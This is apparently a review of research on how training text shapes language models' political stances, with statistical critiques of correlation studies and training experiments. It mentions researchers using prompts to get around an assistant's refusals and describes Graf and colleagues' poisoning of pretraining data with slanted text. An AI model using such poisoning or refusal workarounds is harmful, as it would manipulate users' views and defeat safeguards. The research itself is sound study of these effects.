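For the corpora, a language model read the documents already labelled left or right and decided whether each one supported or opposed each policy. The latest version of the paper tests two models for this job on 200 hand-labelled documents. Their precision averaged 0.77 and 0.78 and their recall 0.88 and 0.84, with the lowest precision, 0.69, on law and order. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus's stance is

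stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

The result runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in support). The table shows the results calculated from the published counts for RefinedWeb. "Liberal society" covers civil rights and protections for minorities, "restrictive financial policy" means budget cuts and lower debt, and "liberal economic policy" means free markets and deregulation.

| Policy | Side that support counts for | Supporting | Opposing | Stance |
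|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | Left | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society | Left | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Expanded social welfare state | Left | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | Right | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy | Right | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
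| Liberal economic policy | Right | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The stance counts depend on the earlier left, right and neutral labels. If the rater that assigned those labels misses right-leaning documents, as it may have done with some of the "neutral" examples from Dolma, the stances in those documents are not counted.

The correlations between models and their training data average 0.88. The table lists some of them, including two from the 2025 version, which used an older rater. Pythia is an older open model trained on The Pile.

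| Model | Training data | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Olmo 2 base (2025) | Dolma | 0.88 |
| Olmo 2 after preference training (2025) | Preferred and rejected answers | 0.93 |

In the 2025 version, open foreign policy was the only issue on which the Olmo 2 base model matched its pretraining text poorly. The model supported it, while the text had no distinct stance. The base model's stances were otherwise similar to the finished assistant's but slightly weaker. Ceron and colleagues attribute the weaker stances to less consistent answers, but can't tell whether post-training strengthened the model's opinions or only made its answers more consistent.

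### How much eight points can show

A correlation from eight points is imprecise. The usual way to get a 95% interval is to convert *r* to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of points, and convert the two results back. For *r* = 0.92 and n = 8, z is 1.59 and the margin is 0.88, which gives an interval of 0.61 to 0.99. For Pythia's 0.66, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.93. The two intervals overlap so much that Pythia may follow its corpus as closely as Olmo 3 does. Both calculations treat the eight issues as a random sample of political issues, which they aren't.

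The wording of the issues also makes a high correlation easy to reach. RefinedWeb leans left on all eight, so its stances are positive for the four left-wing policies and negative for the four right-wing ones. A hypothetical model with a stance of 0.5 on each left-wing policy and −0.5 on each right-wing one would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, even though it doesn't reflect any of the differences between issues within each group. A correlation of about 0.9 may therefore mean only that the corpus and the model both lean left.

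Reversing the sign of the scores for the four right-wing policies removes this effect, because a positive score then means left on every issue. RefinedWeb's scores then run from 0.09 on migration to 0.59 on the environment and average 0.35. The correlation shows whether the model leans further left on the same issues as the corpus, but it no longer depends on overall leaning, because subtracting a constant from every score leaves *r* unchanged. If a model's scores were RefinedWeb's minus 0.7, the model would lean right on all eight issues, averaging −0.35, but the correlation would still be 1.

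With the original signs, the correlation depends on the direction of the lean, since a model that leaned equally far right on every issue would score −0.91. But it doesn't measure how far the model leans, because the invented model scores 0.91 whether its stances are 0.05 and −0.05 or 0.95 and −0.95. A fuller comparison would report the correlation after reversing the signs, along with the average left-right scores of the corpus and the model. The corpora do share a pattern across issues, since the published counts for RefinedWeb and The Pile still correlate at 0.98 with the signs reversed.

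### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used a larger set of narrower questions. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases from a survey in which 1,500 to 2,158 Americans said whether they agreed with each decision. In one case, the court ruled that states could not ban religious gatherings during the pandemic, and 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed.

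Eight models answered the same questions. The researchers wrote six versions of each question, to account for the effects of wording and option order, and collected five answers to each version. A model's score on a case is the share of its 30 answers that agreed with the court.

To score a corpus, the researchers searched it for keywords on each case's subject and for the parties' names. For a case on methods of execution, the search terms were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". In Dolma, they kept between 57 and 2,005 documents per case, all under 4,000 words. Meta's Llama-3-70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the decision) to 5 (strongly supportive) or marked it as unrelated. The corpus's score was the average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

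The keyword search finds text about the exact question the model has to answer, which Ceron and colleagues' broad issues don't guarantee. But it misses documents that discuss an issue in other words, and it may favour text about the lawsuit over text about the policy. The researchers left out a random fifth of the documents 100 times, and the scores barely changed. This shows that the scores don't depend on a few documents, but the test can't detect relevant text that the keywords missed.

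They also checked the ratings by hand. The main text gives a sample of 80 documents, but the appendix describes only 60. Two people labelled 20 of those, and one person labelled the other 40. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones was 0.68, compared with 0.76 between the two people's ratings.

The researchers tested two assistants built on Olmo, an earlier model in the same family that was trained on Dolma, and found correlations with Dolma of 0.57 and 0.63. The 95% interval for the higher one is about 0.36 to 0.80, so the correlation is probably real but much weaker than 0.92. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because averaging many statements into eight broad issues removes noise that remains in single cases. Most models did not correlate significantly with the survey respondents.

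To find out whether a model is significantly closer to a corpus than to a group of people, Xu and colleagues used the Williams test. It compares two correlations that share a variable, here the model's answers:

t = (r_A − r_B) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r_AB) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r_A + r_B)²(1 − r_AB)³) ]

K = 1 − r_A² − r_B² − r_AB² + 2 × r_A × r_B × r_AB

Here r_A and r_B are the model's correlations with A and B, and r_AB is the correlation between A and B. Llama-3-70B had a correlation of 0.53 with the RedPajama corpus and 0.48 with Democratic respondents. The researchers found no significant difference between these two correlations. If the corpus and the Democrats correlated at 0.4 (an invented figure), t would be 0.3, and with 32 cases it has to exceed about 2 for the difference to be significant.

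Both Olmo assistants were significantly closer to Dolma than to the human groups, and so was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result complicates the researchers' conclusion that models reflect their own training data, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what data it trained GPT-4o on. Google's Gemma, whose training data is also undisclosed, correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. Of the models studied, only the two Olmo assistants are known to have been trained on the exact corpus the researchers scored. For four of the others, the corpus only approximates the real training data.

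The exception was BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that had no significant correlation with any of the corpora closest to its training data. Xu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that text in other languages shaped its opinions. T0, whose training data resembles C4, had its highest correlation with C4, but this wasn't significant either.

### Conflicting results on post-training data

Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the Olmo assistants' answers and their post-training data. Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 for Olmo 2's preference data, which seems to contradict this.

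Small samples probably explain much of the conflict. Only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the example dialogues, and only 10 had any in the preference data. A correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant with 15 cases, and about 0.63 with 10. A correlation of 0.57, like the one between one assistant and Dolma, would therefore not have been significant in the preference data. Cases with only one or two matching documents would also have very noisy scores.

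The result of 0.93 isn't strong evidence for an effect of post-training data either. In Ceron and colleagues' counts for Olmo 2, the preference data and the pretraining text both lean left on all eight issues, so a model that had learned its opinions entirely from Dolma would still correlate highly with the preference data.

### Corpora that resemble one another

Different pretraining corpora contain nearly the same political stances. Ceron and colleagues compared four pretraining datasets across the eight issues and found an average correlation of 0.96 between them, with RefinedWeb and The Pile correlating at 0.997. Xu and colleagues also found high correlations among Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, with C4 and The Pile somewhat further apart.

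A model that matches one of these corpora must therefore match the others. If its correlation with corpus A is a, and A and B correlate at c, its correlation with B has to lie between

a × c − √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)) and a × c + √((1 − a²)(1 − c²))

Olmo 3's correlation with Dolma 3 is 0.92, and Dolma 3's correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.956. By the formula, Olmo 3's correlation with RefinedWeb must then be between 0.76 and 0.99, even though RefinedWeb isn't Olmo 3's training corpus.

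Eight issues are too few to show whether a model matches its own corpus better than it matches the others. By the Williams test, Olmo 3's correlation with RefinedWeb would have to be about 0.81 or lower to differ significantly from 0.92. If it were 0.88, the researchers would need nearly 40 issues to detect the difference. They might reach that number by scoring documents on individual statements instead of broad issues, but many statements would have few relevant documents.

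An even better test would be to compare models trained on corpora with different slants. If one corpus favoured nuclear power and another opposed it, and the models trained on them differed in the same way, shared features of the web couldn't explain the match. Judging by BLOOMZ, corpora in different languages might provide such cases, but the models would then also differ in language.

### Fifteen topics in C4

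*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed text in C4 on 15 politically sensitive topics, scoring political orientation and stance separately. Its published code, *Political Bias Detection in Language Models*, has ChatGPT and Claude rate each document from several political viewpoints.

They also used equivalence tests, which can provide evidence that a topic is balanced. If an ordinary test finds no difference between the average score and zero, the cause may be either balance or too little data. An equivalence test checks whether the average lies within a narrow band around zero. After adjusting for testing many topics at once, they found strong left leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, while economic topics were relatively balanced.

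According to *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, 11 of the 15 topics (73%) leaned left, and documents on 12 of them (80%) were mostly supportive. Text on the free market leaned right and supported it, while text on the death penalty leaned left and opposed it.

The summary also shows how much scores depend on the viewpoint. Four personas read the same editorial on tax reform and scored its political orientation from −0.2 (slightly left) to 0.6 (right). For its stance on raising taxes, two gave −0.8, one gave 0 and one gave 0.5. Using several viewpoints reveals this disagreement, but the average still depends on which personas the researchers include and how the underlying model simulates them.

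The researchers then compared C4's stances with those of two small models.

| Model | *r* with C4 | p-value | Topics with the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.030 | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.40 | 0.137 | 80.0% |

With 15 topics, the interval for Llama's correlation is about 0.07 to 0.83, and Gemma's correlation isn't significant. The agreement on direction is weak evidence because C4 is supportive on 12 of the 15 topics. A model that supported everything would match C4 on 80% of them, the same share as Gemma. Llama matched on one more topic. The developers haven't published the two models' training data, so C4 stands in for it here, as RedPajama does for Llama in Xu and colleagues' study.

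The researchers conclude in their abstract that political bias in web corpora can carry over into model outputs. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, but the researchers also fine-tuned models on slanted text, which tests causation more directly.

### When the rater and the model share opinions

All three teams used language models to score the corpora. If a rating model's political slant shifts its scores for ambiguous documents in the same direction, and the tested model has a similar slant, the correlation will be too high. This risk is clearest in Xu and colleagues' study, because Llama-3-70B both rated the documents and answered the questions.

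To see how large the effect can be, suppose a corpus and a model have these true stances on four policies, and the rater agrees with the model. Each measured stance is 80% the corpus's true stance and 20% the rater's opinion.

| Policy | True corpus stance | Stance of model and rater | Measured corpus stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.08 |
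| D | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.24 |

The true correlation between the corpus and the model is zero, but the measured correlation is 0.45.

Using a rater from a different developer reduces the overlap only if its opinions differ too, and many language models lean in similar directions. Precision and recall don't reveal the problem, since a rater can have a recall of 0.85 whether its mistakes fall equally on both sides or mostly on one. Egami and colleagues proposed a correction using hand-labelled documents, which would work here if applied to each issue separately. However, Xu and colleagues' hand-labelled sample averages two or three documents per case, which is too few for that.

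### Measuring base models without asking questions

Base models are best for studying the effect of a pretraining corpus, but they answer survey questions poorly. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites a recent finding that base models' answers depended too much on the wording for a survey to measure their opinions. Random inconsistency in the answers usually lowers a correlation, so it may help explain Pythia's 0.66 but can't explain Olmo 3's 0.92.

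Lerner and Yvon measured perplexity instead, which is how hard a model finds it to predict a text. For a text of L tokens,

perplexity = 2^( −(1/L) × Σ log₂ P(token given the tokens before it) )

If a model gives every correct token in a text a probability of ¼, its perplexity on that text is 4. Lower values mean the text is more predictable to the model. Perplexity was measured on party manifestos, national parliamentary debates and speeches in the European Parliament, using five base models and the assistants built on them.

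In manifestos in ten languages, social democratic parties usually had the most predictable text and nationalist parties the least, but predictability did not change steadily from left to right. On European Parliament speeches, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B had a perplexity of 17.7 for the centre-left group, 17.8 for the main centre-right group, 17.9 for a Eurosceptic group on the right, 19.7 for the radical left and 21.0 for the Greens. A single left-right score for a corpus would not predict this pattern.

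Across the European Parliament's groups, each base model's perplexities correlated with its assistant's at 0.99, or 0.97 for Gemma. The researchers take this as a sign that the differences between groups come from pretraining and that post-training hardly changes them. That fits Ceron and colleagues' finding that base models already have most of the assistants' stances. However, a model can predict a party's speeches well without giving answers that agree with them, and post-training could reverse its answers to a question while leaving these perplexities almost unchanged. Style, frequent formal phrases and the amount of similar text in training could all affect the perplexities.

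Lerner and Yvon had no access to the models' training data, so they couldn't link the differences to any corpus. Researchers could do so by repeating the measurement on Olmo 3, because they can search its training data, Dolma 3, for text by or about each party.

### The case for an effect of training data

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that correlations don't establish causes, but they regard theirs as strong evidence that political bias originates mainly in pretraining, and there is a reasonable case for this view.

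Training makes a model imitate its corpus, so the corpus is likely to have some influence on the model's opinions even without a measured correlation. The base model already shows most of the pattern, so the people who wrote the post-training examples are unlikely to have produced all of it. Xu and colleagues found a link between Olmo and Dolma using different questions, a different rater and a different way of finding documents. Their result doesn't depend on eight broad issues on which the corpus always leans left.

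The similarity between corpora also fits this explanation. If most developers train on similar web text, their models should have similar opinions and match one another's corpora. Ceron and colleagues suggest similar training text as one reason models from different companies lean the same way. GPT-4o's match with Dolma is therefore not evidence against an effect of training data. It shows only that a model can match a corpus it isn't known to have been trained on.

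The strongest reason for caution is that Olmo 3 and other recent base models could have picked up an assistant's opinions before post-training began. Their midtraining includes question-answering data, and recent web text contains a growing amount of chatbot writing. Pythia is a useful comparison because its developers trained it on The Pile and released no assistant version. It has the lowest reported correlation, but eight issues are too few to tell whether this is due to its older training text, its less reliable answers, or chance.

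## Experiments that change the training text

Researchers can test whether training text changes the opinions a model expresses by training copies of one model on different text, keeping everything else the same, and asking each copy the same questions. Correlations between existing corpora and existing models can't show whether the text caused the opinions. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most teams use continued pretraining, in which an existing model gets further next-token training on added text. Others fine-tune a model on example questions and answers.

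### Partisan news and Reddit

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran what they believed was the first study to trace how partisan text affects a model and then the tasks people use models for. They started with RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. Both are very small by current standards. They gave separate copies further training on six corpora of similar size: left, centre and right news, and left, centre and right Reddit forums. The news labels came from AllSides ratings of outlets, and the "centre" forums weren't about politics. The researchers used a classifier to remove hateful posts because they wanted to study the effects of ordinary partisan text.

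The researchers measured the models with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic score (left to right) and a social score (liberal to conservative), each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can't write an answer, so it filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement". The researchers compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "support" with that of words such as "disagree" and "refute". GPT-2 wrote ten responses to each statement, and another program classified whether each response agreed with the statement. In a sample that people checked, the program was 97% accurate on the responses with a clear stance.

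Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. Most shifts were small, but left-wing Reddit text caused a large one in RoBERTa's social score, from 2.97 to −3.03. The table shows the average changes for RoBERTa.

| Added text | Change in social score | Change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

It isn't clear how the researchers averaged these changes. If they ignored the direction of each change, the 6-point shift alone would bring the average for three Reddit corpora to at least 2 points. They suggest that Reddit had more effect on social opinions because its users argue more about social issues, while news covers the economy more. If so, a single slant score for a corpus would not predict which of a model's opinions will change.

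The researchers also split each corpus at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most models ended up further from the centre when trained on the later text than on the earlier text. One exception was RoBERTa trained on right-wing Reddit, which was further left on economics with the later text.

More partisan text and more passes through it did not make RoBERTa much more extreme. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed somewhat without approaching 10 or −10. The effect may level off quickly, or the questionnaire may be too crude to detect further changes in such a small model.

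These results show that the added text caused the shifts, but not which property of the text was responsible. The left and right corpora came from different outlets and forums, so they differed in subject and style as well as viewpoint. Topic can therefore confound experiments too.

### Effects on hate-speech and misinformation detection

Feng and colleagues then trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and false claims. All five learned from the same labelled examples, so any systematic difference between them could come only from the earlier partisan text. The table gives their scores as percentages, and higher scores mean better detection.

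| Text added to RoBERTa | Misinformation | Hate speech against Black people | Hate speech against white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | – | – |
| Left news | 88.6 | 89.9 | 86.2 |
| Left Reddit | 87.8 | 89.8 | 85.1 |
| Right news | 86.5 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Right Reddit | 86.0 | 88.0 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning ones were slightly better at detecting it against white people. The gaps were only a point or two, and the pattern has exceptions. For hate speech against men, the version trained on right-wing news did best and the one trained on right-wing Reddit did worst.

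The left-leaning versions also caught more false claims from right-wing media and missed more from CNN and the *New York Times*, while the right-leaning versions did the reverse. Some of these comparisons may rest on very few test items. One version scored 96.30% on *National Review* and 82.35% on the *Washington Times*, which match 26 out of 27 and 14 out of 17. Still, the experiment suggests that slanted training text can affect a model's decisions in tasks that don't ask for political opinions, an effect that a political questionnaire would miss.

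### Speeches from European parties

Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, trained five copies of Llama 2 Chat, a 13-billion-parameter assistant from Meta, each on the speeches of one group in the European Parliament. They formatted each speech as an answer to "What is your opinion on" followed by the debate's title. To save computation, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The copies then responded to 22 statements from a voting advice website for the 2019 European election. The original assistant refused to give opinions on the statements, so the researchers used three prompts that got around its refusals.

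The copies often chose one answer and then gave an explanation supporting the opposite one, so the researchers also read and scored the explanations. Both the choices and the explanations closely matched the party's real positions for the Greens and the far-right group, but only the explanations did for the radical left. The match was worst for the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group.

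The amount of text doesn't explain this difference. The EPP gave 25,455 of the speeches in the collection and the Greens only 6,398. Chalkidis and Brandl think the reason is the EPP's wide range of views. When they had tried to work out German parties' answers to the questionnaire by hand, they had also been right more often for the Greens (90%) than for the Christian Democrats (75%), who belong to the EPP.

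If this explanation is correct, the spread of opinions in a corpus matters as well as the average. Text that consistently takes a moderate position and text that mixes strong opposing positions can have the same slant score but may produce different models. But the experiment is only a rough guide to pretraining, because the researchers trained a finished assistant on text in question-and-answer form. The speeches also cover 2009 to 2023, and parties can change their positions in that time.

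### Chinese state media in training data

The most thorough evidence comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a *Nature* article by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026). Its six studies trace text scripted or curated by the Chinese state, starting in an open corpus and ending with the answers of commercial chatbots.

The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual web corpus, for documents that share runs of five words with known state-coordinated articles. It found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

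Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. An audit based on outlet labels would therefore have found state-coordinated text in about 0.2% of the Chinese documents instead of 1.64%. Matching word runs also avoids the influence of a rater's own political leaning, because the program only compares strings of words. But it misses paraphrases, and it can match a page that quotes an official statement to criticise it.

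Companies rarely disclose their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised the same material. Waight and colleagues gave the models the first half of phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media. The models produced the second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web text. This is good evidence that similar text was in their training data, but it doesn't show how much there was or which websites it came from.

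### Scripted news compared with matched news

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested the effect of this text on a model. They further pretrained Llama 2 13B, a base model from Meta, on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, other state news matched to it by topic and date, or random web text. They then asked about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics and compared the answers with those of the original model. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on as few as 6,400 state-coordinated documents gave the answer more favourable to the government nearly 80% of the time.

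This percentage is a win rate, and 50% would mean no change. It measures how consistently the answers shift, not how far. If every answer became very slightly more favourable, the win rate would be 100%. To get a rough idea of the size, suppose that the favourability of each model's answers follows a bell curve with the same spread. The win rate is then

win rate = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A win rate of 80% corresponds to d ≈ 1.2, which is a large shift.

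The three kinds of text make it possible to separate several explanations for such a shift.

| Comparison | What could cause a difference |
|---|---|
| Random web text vs. no added text | Any further training |
| Matched state news vs. random web text | News style, political subjects and the slant of ordinary state news |
| Scripted news vs. matched state news | Mainly the wording and viewpoint of the script |

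As an invented example, suppose the win rates against the original model were 55% for random web text, 70% for matched news and 80% for scripted news. The increase from 55% to 70% could come from training on more political text, whatever the articles said. Since the matched and scripted articles cover the same topics on the same dates, that wouldn't explain the increase from 70% to 80%.

Even a perfect correlation between a corpus and a model's answers can't show whether the model learned from the praise for a government or from the subject matter, because a corpus that praises a government usually also contains a lot of text about it. The matched comparison changes the wording and viewpoint while holding the subject nearly constant. The researchers also chose which text each copy received, so the model's developer and its other training data can't explain a difference between the copies.

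The nearly 80% figure compares the trained model with the original one, so it includes any effects of subject matter and further training. The gap between scripted and matched news is less affected by these factors, but it probably understates the total effect of state media because the matched articles also come from state-controlled outlets. The gap could also partly reflect repetition if the scripted articles repeat the same sentences more often.

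The training also made answers in other languages more favourable to the Chinese government. The effect was largest in languages with similar writing systems, which share tokens with Chinese. An audit of only the English part of a corpus, such as Ceron and colleagues' audit of Dolma 3, could therefore miss text in other languages that affects a model's answers in English.

### Commercial models in different languages

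If commercial models learned from the same state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this prediction in two audits. In a blinded comparison, nine people rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of pairs. The pattern also held when language models judged the answers, both for the researchers' own questions and for real users' questions to chatbots. The gap was larger for bigger models, and it also appeared in answers to questions about Russia and North Korea.

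The last study covered 37 countries that each have one dominant language. In countries with less media freedom, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In countries with a very free press, answers in the two languages differed little, and in some cases the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

The language of a prompt can change a model's political answers even without state control of the media. Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* describes a study by Luca Rettenberger and colleagues in which five open models responded to German voting advice statements in both German and English. The answers were more partisan in German than in English. Rettenberger suggests that the models may work better in English because they were trained on more of it, or that the German training text may have different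 political content.

The cross-country pattern is partial evidence against this objection, since a general weakness outside English should also affect countries with a free press. But countries with little media freedom may also have less text online, and companies may handle sensitive questions differently in some languages. The audits are consistent with state media having changed the models' answers, but the causal evidence comes from the training experiment, which covers only Llama 2.

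### Political leanings from text that isn't political

A model can also develop a political leaning from training data with almost no politics in it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied reward models, which score possible answers so that post-training can encourage a chatbot to give the better ones. They first tested three existing reward models trained on people's preferences between answers, and all three gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones.

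To test whether the preferences were responsible, they trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia and four datasets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to provoke false answers, and simple facts that other language models had written. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and they removed the political items they found.

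They then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on one topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. The gap was usually wider for larger models. It was especially wide on labour unions, but the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues checked whether writing style could explain the result. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model might learn to give lower scores to text containing that word. They trained a much simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar political pattern on the dataset of simple facts but not on the other three, so style doesn't explain most of the result.

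The true statements may not have created the leaning. Pythia had already been trained on The Pile, where it may have learned to associate certain political views with scientific or reliable text. Training for truthfulness could then have strengthened that association, which is one of the explanations Communications of the ACM gives. Alternatively, the left-leaning statements that GPT-3.5 wrote may have contained more accurate claims on some topics than the right-leaning ones it wrote. In either case, an auditor who examined only the truthfulness data would have found almost no slant and would not have predicted the result.

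### A few thousand examples after pretraining

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, moved two finished models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to the left or right by training them further on social media posts. The right-wing posts came from Truth Social, whose audience is conservative, and the left-wing posts came from Reddit. A larger Llama model discarded unsuitable posts and wrote an instruction that each remaining post could answer, which produced 9,000 right-wing examples and 11,000 left-wing ones.

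The researchers also made smaller datasets that paired each instruction with a preferred answer from one side and a rejected answer from the other, with 2,800 examples for the right and 2,300 for the left. Training on these datasets also shifted the models' political positions, and it produced more coherent answers than training on raw social media posts. A model trained on unstructured posts with no instructions moved much less towards the intended side on the Political Compass.

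The measurements are fairly weak. GPT-4 scored the answers to five prompts, two of them identical, and several asked for the model's ideology or its opinion of a politician. In one published example, the "left-leaning" version of Mistral calls itself a libertarian. But the overall shifts are clear enough to show that a small amount of late training can change a model's political answers. A developer could therefore train two assistants with different opinions from the same base model, and no measure of the pretraining corpus could predict both.

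The form of the examples probably matters a lot. An example that pairs a political question with an answer directly trains the behaviour that a questionnaire measures, while a blog post in a pretraining corpus affects answers less directly. The 2,300 examples in *PoliTune* therefore can't be compared with 2,300 web pages.

### Training from scratch

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch instead of continuing to pretrain existing ones. They mixed slanted text into ordinary web text from Dolma 3 at three doses, each a tiny fraction of the total. The slanted text favoured one of two rival companies, so the experiment tested commercial preferences rather than political views. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to a statement favouring one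 company and to the same statement with the names swapped, which kept the subject and wording nearly identical.

The base models clearly preferred the favoured company at all three doses. Larger doses usually had larger effects, but the effects grew much more slowly than the doses. The researchers then gave the models ordinary instruction training without any of the slanted text. At the highest dose, the smallest models kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%.

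This is direct evidence that slanted text can influence a model even when it is heavily diluted and spread through a full training run. It is also evidence that the influence can mostly disappear before anyone uses the assistant. A small amount of new text might have much less effect on political views, because a web corpus contains far more text on abortion or taxes, from both sides, than on which of two companies is better. The model will already have been trained on thousands of other documents about those political topics.

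### What continued pretraining can't show

In continued pretraining, the slanted text comes last, and researchers usually test the model right after it. This could overestimate the text's effect, because in a full training run the same documents would be scattered among trillions of tokens, and later text could weaken their influence. It could also underestimate the effect, because slanted text early in training might change how a model processes later text, which an experiment on a finished model can't detect. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which studies how false statements change a model's beliefs, describes continued pretraining as "a localized update relative to original pretraining".

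A developer also can't estimate a corpus's effect by dividing the shift from one of these experiments by the number of added documents and multiplying by the number of slanted documents in the corpus. Waight and colleagues found a strong effect after 6,400 documents, while Feng and colleagues got little extra effect from adding more text. Graf and colleagues' results also rule out a simple proportional relationship, at least for their models.

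Dilution also makes the comparison harder. If 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a corpus come from state-coordinated media, a model has to be trained on about 390,000 Chinese documents for its training set to include 6,400 state-coordinated ones. The others include neutral pages and perhaps some critical ones, whereas Waight and colleagues' model was trained on the state-coordinated documents with none of this other text in between.

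A realistic change to a corpus would also be much smaller than the changes in these experiments. Suppose a developer replaced a tenth of the left-leaning documents in Dolma 3 with right-leaning ones. Left-leaning documents would fall from a measured 3.84% of the total to 3.46%, and right-leaning ones would rise from 2.17% to 2.55%. The left-to-right ratio would fall from 1.77 to about 1.35, but fewer than 0.4% of all documents would have changed. Models trained only on partisan text can't show whether such a change would have a noticeable effect.

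*Layer of Truth* comes closer to using a mixed corpus. Its training text contains true and false versions of the same statements, and the false share ranges from 10% to 100%. Researchers could do the same with left-wing and right-wing articles about the same events. They would also need to add neutral text, because all the training text in *Layer of Truth* concerns the statements being tested.

Two of these experiments also don't show whether the effect of political text in pretraining lasts through post-training. Waight and colleagues used a base Llama 2 model, so its win rate doesn't show how a chatbot built on it would answer. Chalkidis and Brandl trained a finished assistant on political text, which reverses the usual order. Post-training could weaken the effect of the pretraining text, as it did in Graf and colleagues' models.

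A better test would train several models from scratch on the same corpus, changing only the balance of left-wing and right-wing documents within each topic. Researchers would measure the models' slant before and after identical post-training. A small version is practical, since Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, took about nine hours to train on four servers. Models of that size answer questionnaires poorly, but researchers could compare the probabilities these models give to matched left-wing and right-wing statements. The results might not apply to much larger models, since the larger models in Graf and colleagues' experiment generally kept less of the slant after instruction training.
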